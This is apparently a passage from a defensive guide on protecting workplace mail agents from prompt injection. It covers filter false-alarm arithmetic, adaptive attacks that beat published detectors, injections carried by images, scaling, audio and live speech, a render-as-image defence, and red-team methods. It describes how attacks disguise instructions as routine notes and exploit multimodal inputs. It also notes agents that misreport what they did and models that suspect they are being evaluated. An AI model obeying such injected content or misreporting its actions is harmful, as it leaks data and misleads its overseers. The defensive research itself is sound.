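Suppose a company's agents could read 200,000 new items a day, of which 20 are hostile. Its filter detects 95% of hostile items and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, which sounds excellent. It catches 19 of the 20 attacks and misses one. It also flags 0.5% of the 199,980 harmless items, or about 1,000. The share of flagged items that are really hostile is:

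(20 × 0.95) / (20 × 0.95 + 199,980 × 0.005) = 19 / 1,019 ≈ 1.9%

An analyst would therefore open about 54 flagged items for each real attack. At two minutes each, reviewing the day's 1,019 items would take 34 hours. Blocking flagged items automatically avoids the review, but the agents then miss a thousand legitimate messages a day.

Raising the threshold makes the filter flag less text, so false alarms fall and misses rise. The table's figures are invented, except for the middle case already worked out, but the pattern is typical.

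| Threshold | Hostile items detected | Harmless items flagged | Flagged per day | Attacks missed per day | Flagged items that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 2% | 4,019 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.5% | 1,019 | 1 | 1.9% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 216 | 4 | 7.4% |
| Very high | 50% | 0.01% | 30 | 10 | 33% |

The right row depends on how a company uses the flags. A company that blocks flagged messages automatically will probably want a high threshold, because an employee loses a message with each false alarm. A lower threshold is workable if the company only records the flags for later searches.

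### How real classifiers compare

The invented filter is better than most real ones. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on the kind of text agents receive from tools. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a customer service simulation, to collect outputs known to be harmless, then repeated the calls with attacks inserted. At their default settings, the detectors wrongly flagged from 0% to over 90% of the harmless outputs.

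At its default threshold, PIGuard, a detector released in 2025, caught almost three-quarters of the AgentDojo attacks but flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the attacks. In the company with 200,000 items, that change would cut false alarms from about 40,000 a day to 2,000 but let nearly all 20 attacks through. The best detector, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo attacks and all of the τ-bench attacks when it was also set to flag 1% of harmless outputs.

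Published scores are a poor guide to these differences. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA, an older benchmark, but its training data included 1,116 BIPIA examples. Results on ordinary prose don't carry over to tool outputs. One ProtectAI detector flagged 1.2% of plain business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. The outputs PIGuard flagged included a message stating only that a password had been updated.

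Filters can also raise more false alarms on long messages. *LongPIBench* (2026) reports that Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 95% of harmless inputs in an email-summary task, whereas it flagged almost none in Liu's tests. A long text gives a classifier more passages to mistake for an attack, though the two tests may also have configured Prompt Guard 2 differently.

Several detectors react to vocabulary. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that harmless texts could receive near-certain injection scores because they contained security terms, even with no instruction to override anything, and that no threshold removed the trade-off between detection and false alarms. A security team's own newsletter could easily be blocked. Training on harmless look-alikes may help. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), adding such examples cut false alarms on a set of them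 from 65.2% to 0.6%. Adjusting the threshold instead, to bring false alarms to about 5%, left the detector catching only 36.9% of BIPIA attacks. But the added examples and the test came from the same collection, so the improvement may be smaller on a company's real mail.

A company can easily estimate a filter's false-alarm rate by running it over a month of its own stored messages and documents without blocking anything. Since nearly all of them are harmless, the share flagged will be close to the false-alarm rate. The detection rate is harder to measure because it depends on what attackers do next.

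### The Attacker Moves Second

Until late 2025, developers usually tested their defences on fixed collections of known attacks. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt (Nasr, Carlini et al., *The Attacker Moves Second*). Most of these defences had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

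An adaptive attacker repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores how well each one works against the defended system and revises the most promising. Nasr and colleagues ran versions of this process using mathematical optimisation, reinforcement learning and a search in which a language model suggested changes. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

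| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Markers or added instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Test that relies on information hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | All cases tested for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

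Fixed attacks had succeeded against spotlighting and sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2%. We can't rank the defences by the success rates of adaptive attacks, because the researchers tested some of them differently. RPO and Circuit Breakers, for example, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden material out of the model.

Many of the successful attack texts looked like routine office notes. One presented a file deletion as a company rule for rescheduling meetings. A filter that checks such a note out of context can't flag it without also flagging a lot of real company mail. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either.

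Unlike an outsider sending email, the attackers could use a lot of computing power and, in the filter tests, saw the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. But anyone can download several of these detectors and practice against them in private. The results show that a determined attacker can get past these filters, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary criminal would. None of the 12 defenses tested was an isolation design like CaMeL.

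The study changed what counts as good evidence that a filter works. Liu tested only with fixed attacks and, citing Nasr and colleagues, called the resulting detection rates upper bounds.

### Filters tested in 2026

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much less information. Its attack program isn't told which defence is running and receives only the number of its attempts that succeed. It has six rounds of revision for each target. Several of ROPE's developers also worked on *AutoDojo*. The table shows the share of AgentDojo attack cases in which an agent using GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's goal.

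| Filter | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter, which rewrites text to remove instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |

The more resistant Gemini 2.5 Flash model followed the adapted attacks in 4.6% of cases when PIGuard filtered its input, so some of the protection comes from the model. With either PIGuard or ProtectAI, agents on every model also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the filters removed harmless content that the agents needed.

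The adapted attack beat PIGuard in 17.3% of cases when the user's request fully specified the action, and in 54.2% when the request left the action to outside content, as in "do everything on my to-do list". With a request like that, the attacker can write the injection as another item on the list, where it doesn't look like the suspicious commands the filter is meant to detect.

AgentRedGuard, a small classifier, has the most impressive recent results. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) released it in *AgentRedBench*, along with a test of agents connected to workplace services. Their employer, StackOne, developed both. They trained AgentRedGuard on tool results, whereas most older filters were trained on chat messages. It caught 132 of 133 attacks (99.2%) from four services left out of its training and flagged none of 110 harmless results. Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the same attacks, although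 its 22-million-parameter version had caught 60.9% of AgentDojo's in Liu's tests. AgentDojo's attacks tend to be blunt commands, while Dingeto and Leeney's are subtle, such as a note in a customer record that gives a new address for account summaries.

AgentRedGuard reduced the attack success rate from about 87% to 11% on three models. The 11% counts whole attack scenarios, including partial successes, so it isn't the share of hostile texts the classifier missed. The filter adds about 39 milliseconds per tool result on an ordinary processor.

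Dingeto and Leeney tested AgentRedGuard by taking attacks that had worked on unprotected agents and replaying the same texts with the filter on, so attackers had no chance to adapt to it. They explain that the attacks share surface signs, such as audit-log labels and certain kinds of web domain, which a small classifier can learn. An attacker who knows this can leave those signs out, and anyone can practise against the model because StackOne has published it. Detection fell to 85.5% and 90.0% on attacks written by two other AI models, neither of which was trying to evade the filter. Until someone tests AgentRedGuard against attackers who adapt, the 99.2% figure shows only how well it recognises attacks similar to those it has seen.

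The filter also raised no false alarms, but the test included only 110 harmless results, so the true rate could be as high as 2.7%. In the company with 200,000 items a day, that would mean up to 5,400 false alarms a day.

### A warning that came too late

Correctly detecting a malicious instruction is useless if the agent has already acted on it. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reported in October 2026 on a test of Manus, an AI agent that users can connect to Gmail. Researchers at Salt Labs first sent an email with a hidden instruction. Manus began to follow it, but a security mechanism recognised the action as dangerous and stopped it, and Manus told the user.

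The researchers then disguised harmless code with an obscure encoding. While processing the email, Manus decoded the text and ran the code on its server. It warned the user that the email was suspicious, but only after the code had run. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.

A better detector might have recognised the encoding, but attackers can choose from many other encodings. The order of events is easier to fix. A filter meant to prevent harm has to finish before the agent can use a tool, and the agent should wait if the filter fails or times out. Code from an email should never run automatically, whatever the email's score. Salt Labs concluded that such guardrails are "necessary but not sufficient" and that companies must also control what an agent does with its tools.

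A buyer can ask the vendor whether its filter runs before, while or after the agent reads an item, and what the agent can do before the filter finishes.

### Why filters are still worth having

Most attackers won't spend days optimising one email. Nearly all the web injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected reused a few dozen templates, and a filter that recognises those templates is an easy way to remove most bulk attempts. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that good detectors caught roughly 70% to 100% of attack prompts, including many from methods that had succeeded against the underlying models more than 90% of the time. These rates are for jailbreaks and may not apply to mail, but they support the view that filters can catch attacks that aren't disguised as normal text. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers,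 as one part of a larger defence.

Filters also produce alerts. A flagged email gives the security team a sender, a time and wording to search for in other mailboxes, where the same attacker may have sent a version that the filter missed. The team doesn't get this information if the model ignores the malicious instruction without raising an alert.

The company can make the alerts more manageable by combining them with what the agent does next. The software could let the agent read a flagged message but remove its sending tools for the rest of that session. After a false alarm, the manager would lose an automatic reply but still get the summary. The security team would then review only the cases where the agent tried to send something after reading a flagged item. If that happened with one flagged item in fifty, the daily queue would shrink from 1,019 to about 20. The other flags would stay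 searchable, because an attack that only falsifies a summary would not appear in the shorter queue.

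## Handling images, scanned pages and audio

Many agents are now multimodal, meaning they can take in images, scanned pages, audio or video as well as text. A text classifier cannot examine the words in a scanned invoice, because the scan is stored as pixels. If the purchasing manager's agent is multimodal, the words on a supplier's scan can reach the model without passing through any text classifier.

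### How words reach the model as pixels or sound

Older products usually handled a scan in two steps. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turned the picture into text, and the language model then read the text, so a filter could check the text before it reached the model. Many current models take in the picture directly. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* explains that an encoder cuts the image into small patches and converts each patch into the same kind of numbers the model uses for words. The model processes the patches and the user's words as one sequence. It may read "pay this account" in the picture, but the application never has those words as text for a classifier to score.

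Voice products have changed in the same way. Early systems transcribed speech before the language model read it, while newer ones feed the sound to the model directly (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*).

An image can also convey an instruction without containing any words. NVIDIA's security testers showed a model pictures of a printer, a person waving and a globe, and it wrote code to print "hello world". Other sequences of icons produced commands to read or delete a file. Such pictures contain no text for OCR to extract, so filters that rely on OCR would miss the instructions. NVIDIA gave no success rates, so it is unclear how often an attacker could exploit this gap.

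### When the model receives something different

AI products often shrink large images before passing them to the model, and shrinking blends neighbouring pixels. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but show an instruction once the product has shrunk them. A person who opens the attachment sees the harmless version, and a scanner that examines the original file checks the same version.

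In the security firm's main demonstration, a user gave one of these images to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which then sent the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The connector's default configuration approved every tool call without asking the user. The technique also worked on Gemini's web interface and on Google Assistant on an Android phone. Google's Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image but gave the model the small one.

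Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If a product must change an image, it should show the user the version the model will receive. A preview helps less with a mail agent, which may open an attachment while nobody is watching, so any filter should also examine the shrunken version.

Transcription can also introduce differences. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a speech-recognition model that an attacker has tampered with. Whenever a chosen person speaks, the model ends the transcript with an instruction to make a bank transfer, and an ordinary agent that reads the transcript may act on it. The recording is clean, so a reviewer would find the problem only by comparing it with the transcript. The attacker has to tamper with the model first, so this is mainly a reason to be careful about where transcription software comes from.

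### Four ways to handle an attachment

A company that receives scans and pictures by email has four basic choices, some of which it can combine.

| Choice | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the format | Attacks through that kind of file | Employees lose useful work, and pictures inside PDFs or Office files may still get through |
| Extract the text and check it, then give the model the image | Instructions that the extraction software can read and the filter recognises | Pictures without words, and differences between what the software and the model read |
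| Give the model only the extracted text | Instructions that only the picture conveys | Instructions in the extracted text, and the loss of photographs, signatures and layout |
| Take away the agent's tools while it reads | Harmful actions during the reading | A false summary, or an instruction that passes into the agent's notes |

Giving the model only the extracted text can make an attack more effective if nobody has filtered that text. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed instructions in documents and showed them to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model. The model carried out two simple types of instruction in 1.11% of cases when it was given page images and in 41.80% when it was given OCR transcripts of the same pages, even though the transcripts contained recognition errors.

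Extracting only fields such as the invoice number, date and total avoids much of this problem for invoices, but the approach does not work for a photograph of damaged goods.

Removing the agent's tools limits the harm an attack can do even if nobody recognises it. The agent can describe the photograph in a session where it cannot send, delete or share anything, and the manager can decide what to do next. The description is still untrusted content. NVIDIA and Trail of Bits also advise requiring confirmation before sensitive actions, whatever checks the image has passed. For a company that has to accept scans from strangers, removing tools is probably the best starting point, with narrow extraction for routine forms.

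### Testing extraction and warnings

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, September 2026) provides the most useful measurements of these defences. Each of its 100 tasks gave a model a document image, a user's ordinary question about it, and a tool to use only if the user's request required it. An attack succeeded if the image made the model call the attacker's chosen tool with exactly the right details. An attacking model could make up to 1,600 attempts per task, revising them based on the target's responses.

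Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 47% of tasks on GPT-5.5, 47% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then reused the images to test seven defences.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Telling the model to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Telling the model to use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
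| Compressing the image to a lower quality | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution and enlarging it again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Adding extracted text, with suspected instructions removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Adding the same cleaned text and a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Adding all the extracted text, with warnings before and after it | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence worked well on all three models. Blurring the image nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but the attack still worked on Gemini in more than half of the tasks. The warning about tools worked better on Gemini than on GPT-5.5. A company that changes its model should therefore not assume its old defence will still work.

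Surprisingly, cleaning the extracted text helped less than leaving everything in and surrounding it with warnings. This is probably because the model still received the original image in all three extraction tests, so an instruction removed from the text was still in the image. The tests therefore don't measure how well a company would do by withholding the image.

The attackers also optimised every image against an undefended model instead of adapting to the defences, so the table shows how much of an existing attack survives them. Given the adaptive tests of text filters by Nasr and colleagues, it would be unwise to treat even the 3% as an upper limit for a determined attacker.

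In these tests, the researchers attached each image to the user's own message. They expect the attack to work less well when a tool returns the image, as a mail connector typically would. But an outsider wouldn't need access to the company's exact model. Of the images that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, 43% also worked on GPT-5.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Turning untrusted text into pictures

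Also in September, *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) proposed using images as a defence. The software turns every email, web page or other tool result into an image of its text before the model reads it. The manager's request and the vendor's standing instructions remain text. The software doesn't delete or rewrite anything, and the company doesn't need to retrain the model.

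The idea rests on how developers train these models. They teach a model to follow instructions mostly with written examples, while images usually appear as things to describe or answer questions about. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving six models two harmless but conflicting instructions, one in text and the other in an image, such as to write about a cat or about a dog. The models were between two and 300 times more likely to follow the text. They could read the instructions in images, because they nearly always followed them when there was no other instruction.

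The researchers tested the defence on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Moonshot and xAI. They used seven fixed attacks and two sets of tasks, one with user-supplied documents and one from AgentDojo, the simulated environment used to test isolation designs. Converting text to pictures did not increase attack success on any model and usually reduced it. On AgentDojo, for example, the attack success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 83.1% to 41.5%.

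They then ran much harder tests. One program learned short additions that made an attack more effective, and another rewrote whole attacks after seeing the model's responses. Seven experts also spent 144 hours attacking four of the models by hand, at a cost of about $20,000. All three methods could target the picture version directly. The researchers pooled the successful attacks and tried them on six models, using up to 45 pairs that each combined an AgentDojo banking task with an attacker's goal. The attacker succeeded on a pair if any of the pooled attacks worked.

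| Model | Untrusted content as text | Untrusted content as pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The falls for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini are large for a defence that needs no training, especially since the attackers had adapted to it. The two strongest models gained little because they already resisted most of the attacks, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained almost nothing. The 97.6% for Haiku describes a less cautious agent than the default, because the researchers had told it to act without asking for clarification. Under its usual instructions, no attack succeeded in the trials they reported, often because it held back from vague payment requests.

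### What the conversion costs

Text is harder to copy exactly from an image, and misreading one character can make a software repair fail. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the share of tasks completed fell from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 66% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Kimi K2.6 stayed at 65%. Completion of customer service tasks fell by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points.

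For mail, the worrying errors are in account numbers and addresses. When Claude Haiku 4.5 copied text from images, it got 99.4% of all words right but only 92.7% of those containing digits, the @ sign or the start of a web address. Several models added or dropped zeros in long account numbers. A purchasing agent should therefore use ordinary software to take payment details from the original text or a protected supplier record.

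In a test on seven office tasks with long tool results, Haiku completed 90% of runs with text but only 14% when the software put everything into one tall image, partly because the provider rejected the largest files. Splitting the text into pages raised the figure to 99%. Images also use more tokens than text, which increased the cost per task by about 26% to 55% in the customer service and software tests.

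The conversion does not protect against attacks that arrive as images. A scanned invoice is already an image, like the conversion's output, and its sender controls everything about how it looks. Zhang and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model. A company can therefore use the method for the text of emails, but it still needs one of the four choices above for attachments.

### Protection that varies with the page

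In November, Liu, Xu and colleagues examined more closely when instructions in images become less effective. They took 191 sources, each a document with a question about it, and showed six models the same injected instruction as text and as part of a page image. The instructions asked for an extra line after the answer, a different format, or a fixed phrase in place of the answer. Since none asked for a tool call, the results measure whether an injection can change an answer, not whether it can steal mail.

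Every model followed the first two kinds of instruction less often with images than with text, but the size of the drop varied widely. GPT-5-nano added the extra line in 78% of cases with text and never with images. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite went from 94% to 47%. The type of instruction mattered just as much. With images, Qwen3-VL-8B added the line in only 5% of cases but still replaced its whole answer in 78%, down from 99% with text. A company that tested only the extra line would wrongly conclude that Qwen was well protected.

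Page settings also affected the results. Larger type and a wider page with more pixels each raised Qwen's compliance with the replacement instruction by more than 25 percentage points. Qwen complied less often when pages were coarse and hard to read, but it also answered ordinary questions less accurately. Even at normal settings, its score on questions that required combining two passages was only 62% of its score with text. Most of the other models lost little or nothing.

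The results also depend on how many attempts the attacker makes. When the researchers allowed eight different versions of an instruction, the difference between text and images almost vanished for Qwen. Gemini lost most of its advantage on the extra line and the format change, but still did not replace its answer. GPT-5-nano kept its advantage on all three. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the benefit depends heavily on the model, and it suggests that testing only one attempt per document gives overly favourable results.

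The two studies also agree on the likely cause. In a smaller test by Liu, Xu and colleagues, Gemini correctly identified more than 90% of the pictured instructions to add a line or change the format, but carried out many fewer. When the user gave permission to follow the instructions in the document, it followed all of them. The model could therefore read the instructions but, without permission, often treated them as part of the page's content.

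### A weaker form of instruction and an extra way in

Security researchers have usually treated images as an added weakness. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2025) got GPT-4-turbo to follow nearly invisible instructions in photographs up to 64% of the time. But they gave the model only the image, with no competing request from a user. When Chen, Tsai and colleagues added a realistic request, the earlier methods they tried made the three commercial models produce the attacker's tool call in at most 18% of tasks. Their own method succeeded in 47% to 85% of tasks.

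The success of these attacks is consistent with the results in *Render Before Reading*, because the two lines of work make different comparisons. *Render Before Reading* tests whether an instruction that an attacker has already sent as text loses force when it is converted to a picture, and finds that it usually does. The attack research tests what happens when an agent starts to accept pictures from outsiders. The attacker then has another format to try and can design the whole image, rather than controlling only the words that the software converts. This may partly explain why attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 16.7% of cases in one study and 47% in the other, though the tasks and goals also differed.

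An attacker can also combine the formats. Chen, Tsai and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, connected to a public chat channel. The attacker tried to make the agent overwrite a file of standing instructions that it loads at startup. Text alone succeeded in 0% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 32% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding an image raised the rates to 90% and 100%. The researchers then used one image and one message to make a real OpenClaw agent download and run a malicious script. For a mail agent, the equivalent would be an email whose body and attachment support each other. A filter that scores them separately could miss the connection.

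Models follow instructions in images less readily than instructions in text, but this may not last. When Zhang and colleagues trained three open-weight models on harmless instructions in image form, the success rate of attacks through images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Training agents to operate a computer from screenshots could unintentionally have the same effect. A company that converts its email into images would have to check with each new model whether doing so still reduces attacks.

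### Recordings and live speech

There is much less evidence on audio, particularly recorded meetings. None of the studies below tested a workplace product that summarises a meeting and then acts on mail or a calendar.

Chen, Wang and colleagues altered recordings so that they still sounded natural but steered the model, without the attacker controlling the user's own instructions. Across 13 audio models, the average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of harm. The recordings also led three voice agents offered by Microsoft and Mistral to use tools without authorisation in 41% to 65% of trials. The attack requires detailed knowledge of the model or a closely related one, which an attacker can get if the developer has published that model's weights.

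These researchers name meeting recordings as one danger, but most of the clips they tested lasted 15 seconds. In a test of longer clips, using the smallest model and a simple goal, the attack's success rate fell from 97% at one minute to 58% at ten minutes. Altering a longer stretch of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%, so length alone is poor protection. They didn't test hour-long recordings.

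Defences developed for text performed poorly. Warning the model with examples did little against most of the attacks, and asking it to review its own answer caught only 28% of them. A detector that examined which parts of the input influenced the answer caught 93%, but only 69% once the attackers adapted. The detector also needs access to the model's inner workings, which a customer of a commercial assistant doesn't have.

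Live speech raises a different problem because a microphone picks up everyone nearby. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) played hidden or disguised commands while a user was speaking to an agent. In a simulated environment, the 11 models tested followed the attacker's command in an average of 49.37% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 69.10%. Their defence separates the voices, checks whether they belong to the same person and blocks a second voice that seems to give a command. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests in traffic, on a bus or in a park, but 35% with the background noise of an office meeting, which would make it hard to use where a company most needs it.

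Two smaller results suggest that some lessons from images also apply to audio. Zhang and colleagues converted untrusted documents into speech and found that attack success fell from 27.3% to 1.3% on one audio model and from 50.5% to 15.8% on another. They used only fixed attacks and call this a proof of concept. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that a defensive prompt cut average attack success on ten models from 24.5% to 6.4%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.1% to 46.1%. In those attacks the user was trying to misuse the model, so the figures are weak evidence about attacks by a stranger on a call.

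A caller can attack a meeting assistant without altering the audio, by speaking an instruction that then appears in the transcript. A text filter can at least check the transcript, which is a reason to prefer products that transcribe first over those that give the model the audio directly. The assistant can then write its summary without access to tools. If the summary lists an action, such as sending a contract to a supplier, the organiser should confirm it with the colleague who supposedly agreed to it.

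## Red-team testing before release and after each change

The published success rates for filters, isolation designs and image defences all come from other people's agents, tools and data, so a company that combines several of these protections around its own mail agent has to red-team it to find out how they work together. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend red-teaming during development and at regular intervals once the agent is in use.

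### Choosing the outcomes that matter

A test plan should start with a list of harmful outcomes, because testers otherwise drift towards whatever is easiest to make the agent do. Suppose the purchasing manager's agent summarises supplier mail and sends replies to approved suppliers. Its list might have five entries:

- One supplier receives another supplier's quote.
- A summary gives a false price or bank account.
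- The agent forwards mail or shares a folder with an outsider.
- The agent deletes or alters messages.
- An instruction stays in the agent's memory and affects a later task.

OpenAI's guide lists failures including prompt injection, stolen authority, connectors that change after approval, actions that repeat out of control, and tampering with logs. The guide also recommends testing tools in combination as well as separately.

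Red-team tests need a separate success rate for each attack outcome, because an average gives little information about any one of them. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute), reports an average success rate of 57% across five attacks. One attack made the agent send a harmless email to a stranger. Another made it email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom.

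### Building a copy of the workplace

Testers need a copy of the agent's working environment that holds no real data. The model version, standing instructions, connectors, permissions, filters and approval screens should match the live system exactly, since any difference can change the result. The suppliers, quotes and contracts in the copy are invented. Each confidential document can contain a unique string of characters, so testers can search for it in outgoing mail and web requests. All outside addresses should lead to mailboxes the testers control.

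The copy should also look used, with months of routine correspondence and no folder called "test", because an agent that treats the mailbox as a test may be more careful there than in the manager's real one. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The six agencies give a similar warning about agents in general, and advise varying test conditions, including timing and whether other agents are present. It isn't clear how much such suspicion affects prompt injection results.

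### Planting hostile content and letting testers adapt

The testers then try to cause each outcome through each route by which an outsider's content can reach the agent, because testing one route doesn't show whether the others are safe. For a mail agent, these routes include the visible and hidden parts of a message, attachments, calendar invitations, comments in shared files, scanned pages and meeting transcripts.

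A first round of testing with known attacks takes little effort and finds obvious faults, but it is not enough to justify a release, as the US AI Safety Institute showed in January 2025. Its staff used AgentDojo, the simulated workplace used for many of the isolation results, to test an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red-teamers from the US and UK institutes then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded in 81%.

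Their method is worth copying. They wrote the attacks using a random part of the tasks in AgentDojo's office setting and measured the 81% on tasks they had held back, so the result did not come from fitting an attack to one request. The same attacks also worked in the travel, banking and chat settings, which suggests that an outsider doesn't need to know much about a company's systems to attack them.

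Testers should therefore see what the agent did after each attempt, know which defences are running, and have days rather than hours to revise their attacks. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* similarly says that testers learn little about a system's susceptibility from weak attacks, so Google's programs make each attack as strong as they can. The programs then measure how well the attack works across many conversation histories, because a real attacker doesn't know what else is in the prompt. A company can do the same by testing each successful email on several mailboxes and with several wordings of the manager's request.

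### Recording what the agent completed

An agent's answer is poor evidence of what the agent did. It can report that it ignored a suspicious email after acting on it, or that it sent a message that the mail server blocked. Testers should take their results from the sent folder, the receiving mailboxes, the web logs and the file permissions.

OpenAI's guide distinguishes an attempted action from a completed effect, and a test log should record them separately. If the agent tried to send a quote to an outsider and the recipient list stopped it, the company suffered no harm, but the model was fooled and only one control prevented a leak. The security team will want to know how often that happens, and they couldn't tell from a log that recorded only "attack failed".

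The same test runs should include ordinary work. Testers can give the agent perhaps a hundred normal requests, some with hostile mail in the folder and some without, and count how many it completes correctly. They should run these requests with the protections on and off, because a defence that stops every attack by blocking most of the work would score well on attack tests alone.

A red-team test is also a convenient time to check the alerts and the off switch. Someone outside the test team should confirm that each blocked or completed attack raised an alert that identified the right agent. Testers should then switch the agent off in the middle of a task. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a token valid in another service, and that revoking a token may not stop work already under way, so testers have to check that the work has stopped and that the tokens are no longer valid. Full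 response drills should wait until the off switch works.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a true success rate of 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result therefore rules out rates much above 1% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out 1%. In general, after *n* failures and no successes, the highest rate *p* that remains plausible satisfies

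(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

At 1% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

| Attempts with no success | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

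The total number of attempts also doesn't show how few tested each outcome. A team that tests five outcomes through six routes, with ten attempts at each combination, makes 300 attempts but only 60 for each outcome. The rate of leaking a quote could therefore still plausibly be nearly 5%.

If one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the ceiling would have risen only from 1.0% to about 1.6%. That small statistical difference would matter a great deal in practice, because the testers would have a working attack that someone could study to fix the weakness it exploited.

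### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Neither assumption holds for attacks on agents, and the two errors push the formula's result in opposite directions.

Repeating similar attacks usually achieves less than it would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a strong attack on that model, released in late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. Independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once in 38% of cases after ten tries and 99% after 100, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. CAISI found the same pattern when it tried each of its five attacks 25 times and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had had a 57% chance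 on each try, at least one of the 25 tries would almost always have succeeded.

In an extreme case, an attack always works on five tasks in a hundred and never on the rest. The success rate is then 5% whether testers attempt each task once or a thousand times.

An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, and may find a new method that works nearly every time. The rise from 11% to 81% came from better attacks, and repeating the old ones would not have predicted it. If 300 test attacks all fail, that result limits the estimated success rate only for attacks like those 300. Varied attacks by testers who learn from each failure are therefore much more useful than repeating the same attack as many times, though there is no simple formula for how much more.

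### Subtle attacks on business services

AgentRedBench, which Dingeto and Leeney released in June 2026 with the filter AgentRedGuard, is one of the public tests that most closely match a workplace mail agent. It has 215 scenarios across 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Workday. In each, a user makes a reasonable request, and the agent reads a record that an outsider has altered. The attacks exploit details that the request leaves unspecified. They change who receives a message, change what it contains, or place a link in the agent's answer for the user to click.

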